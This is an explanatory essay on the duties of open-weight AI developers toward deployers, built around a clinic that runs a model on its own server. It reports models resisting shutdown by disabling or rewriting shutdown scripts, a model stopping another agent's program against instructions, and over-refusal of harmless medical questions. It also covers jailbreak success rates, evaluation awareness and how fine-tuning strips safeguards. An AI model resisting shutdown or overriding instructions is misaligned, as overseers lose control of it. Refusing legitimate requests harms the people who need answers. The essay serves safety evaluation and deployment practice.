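# What developers of open-weight AI models owe deployers: documenting the limits of safeguards and providing tools to adjust behaviour

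## Open-weight models and who controls what after release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model, and they determine how the model responds to text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a full copy. They can run it without the developer's permission or knowledge, and they can alter it.

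People want their own copy of a model mostly for practical reasons. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite sensitive data that must stay on particular premises, unreliable internet, and languages and professional tasks that developers of closed models may neglect. Quality is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

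People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what most developers publish. In software and in science, the term implies that outsiders can see the code, data and methods. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the developer can rebuild the model from scratch. Openness is better thought of as a spectrum, and open-weight releases cover part of it. Deployers can run and change an open-weight model, but they usually cannot inspect its training data and must rely on the developer's account of it.

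### The parties, and a clinic

The developer trains the model and publishes its weights. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face, GitHub or ModelScope stores the files and accompanying documents and provides them to anyone who requests them. A modifier changes the weights, usually by further training, and uses or republishes the result, called a derivative. The deployer runs the model in a product or service for others, and the end users are the people who type questions into it. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and EU law draws the boundaries between them differently.

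A clinic might want a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines, symptoms and appointments without sending their messages to an outside company. To do this, it could download an open-weight model and run it on its own server. The clinic would then be the deployer, and its patients would be the end users. If the clinic trained the model further on its own material, it would also be a modifier.

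The clinic could obtain the hardware for this. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in two sizes in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Stronger open-weight models have appeared since, but the gpt-oss documentation is still a convenient guide to the clinic's position because OpenAI discusses health uses in it directly.

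The clinic could instead rent access to an open-weight model from a company that runs it on its own servers. That company could then filter and monitor the traffic, and the clinic would be in roughly the same position as a customer of a closed model. The harder and more relevant case here is a clinic that runs the model itself.

### Two layers of safeguards

Developers build safety measures in two places. Those built into the weights are called model-level safeguards. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data. It later trained the models to refuse a range of requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around such refusals.

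Other measures, called service-level safeguards, run on the developer's own service. They include filters that check what users send and what the model returns, software and staff who look for patterns of abuse, identity checks, and account bans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes much the same distinction between "model-based" defences, which are hard to separate from the model, and "scaffolding-based" defences, which sit outside it.

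Suppose a patient hints to a chatbot that she may harm herself. On a large developer's own service, a filter may flag her message before the model processes it. The model may respond with care and suggest where to find help, because its training favours that response. A second filter may check the answer before she sees it, and the exchange may go to a reviewer. If a clinic runs its own installation of an open-weight model, only the model's trained response remains unless the clinic has built the other safeguards.

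Developers acknowledge that open weights do not include all the protections on their own services. OpenAI states that some deployers "will need to implement extra safeguards" to reproduce those protections, and it chose the name "model card" over "system card" because others will build and maintain the systems in which gpt-oss runs. DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy takes a similar position. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, so the company assesses downloads and its own service separately. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy requires DeepSeek to test any model it intends to publish with service-level safeguards removed, since downstream users could run it that way.

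Much of the research on this subject concerns people who remove safeguards on purpose. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe that anyone who runs a model can trivially switch off an external filter. Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it does not count a model's own refusals as a durable safeguard, because others can train them away.

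The clinic's downloaded model never had the outer layer of safeguards, though the clinic did not want to remove any. A chat window looks the same with or without that layer. A manager who tries the developer's public chatbot, finds it careful, and then downloads the weights has installed a different system from the one they tried. Only tests of the downloaded model can show how much the two differ.

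### What arrives with the download

The clinic receives the weights, a licence, a model card and sometimes a guard model. The table compares the clinic's position with that of a customer who uses a typical large developer's own service.

| | Developer's own service | Clinic's own server |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour, such as refusals | Present | Present, until someone changes the weights |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer runs them | Only if the clinic installs them |
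| Monitoring for misuse and faults | The developer does it | The clinic must do it |
| Staff who investigate abuse and close accounts | The developer employs them | None, unless the clinic assigns someone |
| Corrections after release | The developer applies them for everyone | The clinic must find, test and install them |
| Patients' messages | Pass through the developer's computers | Stay on the clinic's premises |

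The clinic chose this route because of the last row, which also partly explains the rows above it, since a developer that never receives the messages cannot screen them.

The licence sets out what the clinic may do with the weights. OpenAI releases gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard, permissive software licence, and adds a short usage policy. A licence can forbid a use but cannot technically prevent it.

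A model card is the document in which the developer states a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. The gpt-oss model card includes results that could help a clinic choose between the larger and smaller models. On HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, the larger model scored 57.6 and the smaller 42.5, both at their highest reasoning setting. On a harder subset, they scored 30.0 and 10.8. A clinic that picks the smaller model to save on hardware therefore gets much weaker performance, especially on difficult conversations. On a translated test of general knowledge, the smaller model answered 81.2 per cent of questions correctly in Spanish but only 50.1 per cent in Yoruba.

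OpenAI also writes that the models "do not replace a medical professional" and that it does not intend them for diagnosis or treatment. The clinic has to decide which questions its chatbot should answer, and OpenAI's statement does not make that choice obvious. A question about whether two medicines are safe together is arguably neither diagnosis nor treatment, or part of both.

The clinic can then adjust the model it has downloaded. The simplest way is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's messages that defines the model's role and rules. The clinic might write that the chatbot should give only general information and should direct anyone with chest pain to the emergency number. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, so that the deployer's rules take priority over a patient's request to ignore them. This ranking depends on a message format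 that marks who wrote each part of the conversation. OpenAI says that using the format correctly is critical to getting the models' best capabilities. Even with the correct format, the model may not follow the system prompt, because training makes it likely to obey but does not guarantee it.

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves by training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand answers written by the clinic's nurses. This might give the clinic a model that writes in the clinic's style and follows its procedures, but it might also unintentionally weaken the refusals the clinic was relying on.

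A guard model is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed under a policy, leaving the main model unchanged. The clinic's software then decides what to do with a message that fails. Some developers publish guard models, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-safeguard. A guard model restores part of the outer layer, but only after the clinic has installed it, connected it to the chatbot and found the computing power to run both. An attacker can easily disable such a filter, but that matters little here. UK AI Security Institute researchers judge external safeguards useful against accidental harm and as components that downstream developers can build into their products, which is how the clinic would use them.

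### No recall and no automatic repair

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both describe release as irreversible. The developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies will still work. The UK AI Security Institute notes that withdrawing the download does slow the model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make a bad model obsolete sooner.

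Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version without its customers having to do anything. It cannot do the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face at the time of their paper.

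Permanence benefits a deployer because nobody can withdraw the clinic's model or alter it overnight. The model that staff tested in March is the one that patients use in October, but any faults it had in March remain.

If gpt-oss had the same fault as GPT-4o, someone would first have to notice it, which would be hard for the developer because it cannot observe how the clinic's copy behaves. The developer would then have to train and publish a corrected version. The clinic would have to hear about it, but the developer may not know that the clinic exists, since anyone can download the weights. The clinic would then have to download the new weights, repeat its own tests, redo any fine-tuning it had done on the old weights and install the result. If any of these steps failed, patients would be left with the faulty model. If the clinic had started from a derivative, it would probably also have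 to wait for the modifier to rebuild that derivative on the corrected weights.

Tse and colleagues point out that corrections to open-weight models work only if downstream users adopt them, which is not guaranteed. They add that a large share of applications are built on a few base models, so one unrepaired flaw can cause similar failures in many places at once. For example, a hospital, a pharmacy and an insurer could all be using models with the same flaw without knowing that the others are affected.

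This makes the moment of release unusually important. A developer that runs its own service can make up for some gaps in its documentation later by watching what goes wrong and changing the system. A developer of open weights has to rely mostly on what it included in the release and on any later notices it can get deployers to read. The clinic controls everything about its installation but knows much less than the developer about how the model was trained and where it fails. What must the clinic be told about the limits of the safeguards it downloaded, and what must it be given so that it can adjust the model's behaviour and add the protections that were not included in the download?

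## Limits of the safeguards in the model as downloaded

A limitation of a safety measure is a stated condition under which the measure fails or is untested. For example, a developer might write that its model refuses requests for help with self-harm in English, but that the developer has not tested those refusals in Somali. A clinic with Somali-speaking patients could then run its own tests in Somali or offer its chatbot only in English.

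A general disclaimer does not help deployers make these decisions. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, NVIDIA's page for a DeepSeek model it hosts, includes a notice that the model is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA". The notice might matter in a dispute over responsibility, but it gives a clinic no reason to configure anything differently. A warning that a model may produce harmful output is no more useful, because it applies to every language model in every setting.

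A capability limit is something the model cannot do, whether useful or harmful. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. A weaker model may be less useful to a clinic as well as to a criminal, but the estimate does not show which requests the model refuses.

A low refusal rate can reflect a model's poor command of a language as well as a weak safeguard. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small, older open-weight models on 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. The models refused 83 to 100 per cent of the requests in English but only 5 to 60 per cent in Somali. For three of the four models, most of the Somali answers neither refused nor helped, because they were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Llama 3.1 8B refused 7 of the Somali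 requests, complied with 12 and produced unusable text for the other 81. It also answered only one of 50 harmless Somali questions helpfully.

Llama's main problem in Somali is therefore its limited ability in the language. Gemma 2 9B, the strongest of the four models in Somali, wrote all nine of the harmful answers that Dahir judged coherent Somali. A failure to refuse matters more as a model gets better at the language. The remedies would also differ, since the clinic should not offer Llama in Somali at all but might offer a more fluent model with an added filter.

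### Languages, topics and long tasks

How much safety a model loses outside English is still in dispute, and the loss seems to depend heavily on the model. Government institutes from several countries tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in the other nine languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. In some languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The institutes mostly relied on a single run per language and a small pool of human reviewers. They also anonymised the results by model, so a deployer cannot tell which scores belong to the model it is considering.

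*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) shows an even smaller gap. On its 0-to-1 safety scale, adding prompts in three other languages to the English ones lowered scores by an average of 0.03 across the 12 models that did not already have perfect scores. Because English makes up a quarter of the combined sample, the average gap between English and the other three languages is about 0.04. DeepSeek V3.2 scored slightly higher on the combined set than in English alone, while Qwen3-235B scored 0.07 lower.

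Other tests have found wider gaps. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 to the 375 translations of those prompts into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software translated the prompts and labelled the answers, so the exact rate is uncertain. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers 59 languages and newer models. The Olmo, Gemma and Apertus models failed 2.4 to 4.4 times as often on translated prompts as on English ones, while the failure rates of Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss stayed near or below 1 per cent throughout. Because the gap varies so much between models, a clinic cannot tell from a model's English score how safe it will be in Bengali.

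The low failure rate of gpt-oss came with frequent refusals of harmless requests. The smaller gpt-oss model refused 32 to 45 per cent of the harmless requests that the researchers had paired with harmful ones. This matters a great deal in medicine, where frightened people and people who intend harm can ask nearly the same question. A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets needs to know how many are dangerous. If the chatbot treats the question as a request for help with poisoning, the safeguard itself causes harm. The clinic therefore needs the developer to report how often the model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

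Gaps in topic are harder to spot because a long list of tests can look complete. The government institutes tested privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to attack. Dahir's set does include self-harm, but with only ten requests in each language. These tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A patient who asks whether she can double her dose after missing a day is not making a harmful request, but a model that passes every refusal test could still give her a dangerously wrong answer.

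Most of these tests also consist of one request and one answer. Models increasingly use tools in long tasks, for example to search files, run programs or change a calendar, and they can fail in different ways there. Anthropic, an AI developer, ran simulations of tool use on DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and several closed models, and it separates two kinds of failure. Refusal tests measure harmful compliance, in which the model carries out a user's harmful request, but not agentic misalignment, in which it acts against the user's instructions.

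The Chinese safety group Fangcun AI found examples of the second in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model stopped another AI agent's program during a long task to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere with that program. When warned that shutdown was imminent, it also disabled software intended to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. This limitation is useful to know about because a deployer can easily add such an instruction to the system prompt. A clinic can probably ignore these results if its chatbot only answers questions, but not if the chatbot can book and cancel appointments.

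### Weakness under deliberate attack

Jailbreaks weaken some models' refusals far more than others'. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 responded harmfully to 0.33 per cent of direct requests and 9.60 per cent of requests that used a jailbreak. For V3.2-Speciale, a variant of the same model, the rates were 11.67 and 45.33 per cent. Anyone who read the results for V3.2 and then downloaded Speciale would have a model that responded harmfully to direct requests about 35 times as often, even though nobody outside DeepSeek had changed either model's weights.

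*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request tried, yet attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time. No one could have predicted this from the refusal rate on direct requests, although that rate was accurate.

A prankster, or a patient determined to get a particular answer, might get the clinic's chatbot to break its rules and give dangerous medical advice under the clinic's name. Weapons are less of a concern for the clinic, because someone who wants help with one can download the same weights and does not need the chatbot. The published attack results concern weapons, cyberattacks and similar topics, so they are only indirect evidence about the risk of dangerous medical advice. They do suggest that the clinic should not rely on the model's refusals to stop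 users who are trying to get past them.

### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, is one of the few public tests to measure the same open-weight model with and without the protections around it. DeepSeek released the model in August and paid Concordia AI to evaluate it, for a fee agreed in advance and not tied to the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and it states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, cites Concordia AI's account that DeepSeek had agreed to these terms.

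These terms removed the most direct ways a client could shape a report. Other incentives remain, since an evaluator may hope for further work from the companies it tests. Concordia AI also has ties to Z.AI, a developer in the comparison group, with which it wrote a risk framework. The report offers some reassurance because it includes several findings that DeepSeek is unlikely to have wanted to publicise.

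Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that Concordia AI's 84-page report on the model includes 36 tests: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with GLM 5.3 from Z.AI, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GPT 5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

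The evaluators did only black-box testing, sending requests through a programming interface and studying the outputs without examining the weights. They tested with and without additional guardrails, which count as service-level safeguards in this report. The tests without guardrails more closely match what a clinic downloads, but they do not cover copies that someone has trained further.

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas, though it exceeded human baselines on some biological tests. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities "do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". A deployer's risk also depends on how well the safeguards hold, and this differed greatly between the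 two conditions.

In one test of loss of control, the model worked in an environment containing a script that would shut it down. It rewrote such scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, notes that the public summary does not give the number of cases behind these rates, which greatly affects their precision. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 40 per cent rate would be about 17 to 69 per cent if there were 10 cases, and about 36 to 44 per cent if there were 500.

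Concordia AI also tested the model with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the model's previous answers. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks. Subtracting one range from the other would not show how much protection remains, because the summary does not match each loss to the gain in the same area. But the size of the gains shows that much of the guarded model's resistance came from the guardrails rather than its weights.

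The model's dependence on a service-level safeguard is a limitation in the sense defined above, because the better results hold only while the guardrails are running. Concordia AI reports that the model breaks safety rules much more often without guardrails than through a guarded interface.

DeepSeek's earlier models were released with less protection in the weights. Researchers found that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) calls this unsurprising, since R1 had not undergone extensive safety training, and includes some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek V3. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was substantially safer than the version released in April.

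### When the model recognises the test

Concordia AI's researchers audited the logs and, on some typical benchmarks, often found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness. One of these benchmarks measured resistance to shutdown, and Faisal reports such signs in 80 per cent of the unguarded shutdown runs. Concordia AI advises care in interpreting its own results on these benchmarks.

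The true rate of script-rewriting could be above the measured 40 per cent if the model behaves better when it detects a test. It could also be lower, because a model that treats the scenario as a story may do something dramatic that it would not do on a working server.

There is some evidence that the framing of a harmful request affects how often models comply. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 mostly small open-weight models the same harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when it described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, including by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2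 7B.

These results make it hard to attribute the drop in compliance to test recognition alone, since telling the model that the situation was real had much the same effect as mentioning grading. Perhaps both framings make the stakes more prominent. A deployer cannot apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness to a published failure rate, because neither the size nor the direction of the correction is known.

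Detecting this awareness is also difficult. In the same study, 24 of 37 models distinguished test conversations from real ones better than chance, but even the best model was worse at this than people. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined represented the difference between tests and real use in at least some layers, so a model can represent the difference without stating it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and Bharadwaj, 2026) found that changing the model that generated the "real" conversations could change which models ranked as most aware.

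*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable. Fangcun AI attached a warning like Concordia AI's to its own DeepSeek results. Results are probably more reliable for a clinic's everyday questions, which look less like a staged test than a shutdown script does, but none of these studies tested that.

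### What the clinic would wrongly infer from the guarded scores

Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with guardrails on, is as safe as or safer than comparable open-weight models. Suppose the clinic's manager reads this, downloads the weights and considers the question of safety settled.

The most direct mistake would be to expect the guarded failure rate from an unguarded model. On the shutdown test, the clinic would expect a failure rate of 12 per cent and get one closer to 40. It may also have chosen the wrong model, because models can rank differently without guardrails. A rival that did worse with guardrails might have had more of its safety built into the weights.

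The clinic could not assume it would get the guarded scores by installing its own filter either, because the gains of 18.2 to 47.3 points came from the particular guardrails that Concordia AI tested. Another filter might do better or worse, so the clinic would have to test it together with the model.

The manager could also overestimate the risk. The 40 per cent figure is a share of selected test cases and does not mean that the chatbot would misbehave in 40 per cent of conversations with patients. A chatbot without access to the server's files cannot rewrite a shutdown script. The fall of 40 to 65 points applies to persistent attacks, which most patients do not attempt.

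But neither set of scores covers the clinic's main concern. None of Concordia AI's five areas is medical advice. The model could resist every attempt to get help with a chemical weapon and still tell a patient on blood thinners that ibuprofen is fine for her headache. To find out how often it makes errors like that, the clinic would need to test the downloaded weights on medical questions in the languages its patients use.

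## Limits that appear when the weights are changed

A test of the downloaded weights applies only to those weights. If the clinic trains the model further on its nurses' answers, neither the developer's results nor the clinic's own earlier tests can show whether the safeguards still work.

A deployer can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for an innocent purpose, or someone who wants harmful help can remove them deliberately. The clinic needs to know about accidental loss because it could cause the loss itself and could test for it. It has no reason to remove its own model's safeguards and cannot stop others from removing theirs, so deliberate removal mainly concerns the developer deciding whether to publish the weights, and the governments and outside evaluators who examine that decision.

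### Accidental loss

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* gave early evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They tested the models before and after with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After one pass through the data, the harmfulness rate, defined as the share of answers that scored 5, rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

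Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the fine-tuning data only partly restored GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Adding 250 examples cut its rate of harmful responses from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1 per cent, still four times what it was before fine-tuning.

Both models are obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned copies of eight open-weight chat models from 2024 and 2025. In 84 of the copies, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

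The researchers made most of the copies with LoRA, a common, low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table covers the main experiment, in which they trained seven of the models three times on each dataset, using 1,600 examples per run.

| Training data | Copies that complied at least 10 points more often | Typical rise in harmful compliance |
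|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, except in one model |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

The type of data matters. Perhaps collections of general instructions teach a model to do whatever it is asked, while exam questions teach something narrower. But the pattern has exceptions. Training on mathematics problems raised OLMo 2 13B's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points, and a deployer could not have predicted this from the data.

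Harmful compliance also varies by chance. When the researchers repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random seed, it typically differed by 5 points and in one case by 26. A clinic that retrains its chatbot in the same way every few months therefore cannot assume that each new version is as safe as the last. Short runs can also weaken refusals. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, about two-fifths of the typical rise in harmful compliance had already happened after 25 of the 200 training steps.

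Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, weakened the safeguards more than LoRA did. Two models complied with 0.7 and 3.1 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets, and with 41 to 84 per cent afterwards.

The models in this study have 8 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. The largest Qwen3 model lost less than the smallest, which weakly suggests that size helps. A deployer would be unwise to rely on that without results for the model it uses.

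To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it to that model's fine-tuned copies. At the last word of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 copies, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the activity for harmful requests had become more like that for harmless ones. Fine-tuning apparently left the models able to distinguish harmful requests but weakened the link between that distinction and refusal. This is encouraging for repair, since a model would not have to relearn what is harmful, but the classifier's success does not show that the model itself uses the information the classifier found.

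### Fine-tuning on medical data

Exam questions are a poor stand-in for nurses' replies to patients, so the good MedQA result gives the clinic only limited reassurance. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeTune* that fine-tuning on harmless medical, legal or programming data can weaken a model's refusals. This weakening occurs in the fine-tuned copy, not in the model the developer released, so whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure it.

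Seth and colleagues offer software to repair such damage, so they have some interest in stressing the risk. But nurses' replies resemble general instructions more than exam questions, and training on general instructions weakened refusals most in the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues.

A clinic that fine-tunes a model could lose other safety behaviour besides refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version did worse on all six measures of clinical safety, which included keeping priorities in the right order, handling contradictory information and treating demographic groups alike. A single pair of models cannot show whether medical data in general causes this or one training run went badly.

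Other pairs suggest that the training method matters a lot. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the general models they came from, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Medical fine-tuning can evidently preserve safety, but a deployer cannot assume that it will.

Developers do not always warn deployers that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) advises against using Inkling for medical decisions without additional fine-tuning, validation in the specific field and human oversight, but it does not mention this risk. The card also rightly tells deployers to run their own safety evaluation and add filters. However, a clinic could test Inkling, fine-tune it as recommended and then use it with patients without testing the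 fine-tuned version. The card could prevent this with one sentence telling deployers to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning.

### Worst-case fine-tuning tests

Deliberate removal of safeguards needs a different kind of test, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be capable of answering it. Someone with the weights can use the released model or any altered version they can make, and will choose whichever helps most. The released model's score is therefore only a lower bound on the danger. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer trains its own model towards harmful capability before release to estimate how much greater the danger is.

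In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker changed its weights. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused and made others as capable as they could in biology or cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous there.

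A released model's score can understate what the model can do once its weights are changed. On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered models with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it performed about as well as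 o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The released model had never refused those tasks, so its original score already reflected most of what it could do. It failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. The gap between the lower bound and the model's true capability therefore depends on how much of a low score comes from refusals.

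OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it concluded that the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models without substantially advancing them. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models they compared it with, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also used fairly small training sets and simple tools. A more resourceful attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, so even a worst-case test like this one only improves the lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

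In July 2026, Thinking Machines similarly concluded that releasing the weights of Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and carried out a fine-tuning study to estimate worst-case capabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, it tested variants with suppressed refusals. It published no scores for these variants, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning in the way they can check OpenAI's.

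In outside testing of Inkling, Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. But the worst-case study was about weapons and cyberattacks, so the clinic cannot tell from it how Inkling would respond to a suicidal patient after fine-tuning on appointment queries.

Some developers disclose that they skipped the worst-case test. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for writing code, explains that Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a potential attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak, because Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and an attacker without expertise may only need to download one of these models.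 Meta's disclosure is still useful, because readers know to treat its scores as a lower bound.

Meta's tests provide a small example of the problem. On a set of hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b sometimes offered general advice instead of attempting the task. Meta suspects that these "soft refusals" partly explain why the model solved none of the hardest challenges.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both assessed risk largely by what their model would add to the open-weight models already available. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level without any one developer having made a large one. They recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

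### The safety gap

The safety gap puts a number on how much danger the safeguards are holding back:

safety gap = dangerous capability with safeguards removed − dangerous capability with safeguards intact

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software to estimate the safety gap. Measuring it directly would require realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be hazardous to publish. The software therefore measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge, and multiplies it by compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

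In tests of Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on biology questions rose with model size, from about 55 to 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, while those with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95 per cent.

Suppose that both the smallest and the largest model comply with 4 per cent of dangerous requests before their weights are changed and 90 per cent afterwards. The accuracy figures are approximately those from the study.

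| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Capability with safeguards intact | 0.55 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.03 |
| Capability with safeguards removed | 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.50 | 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77 |
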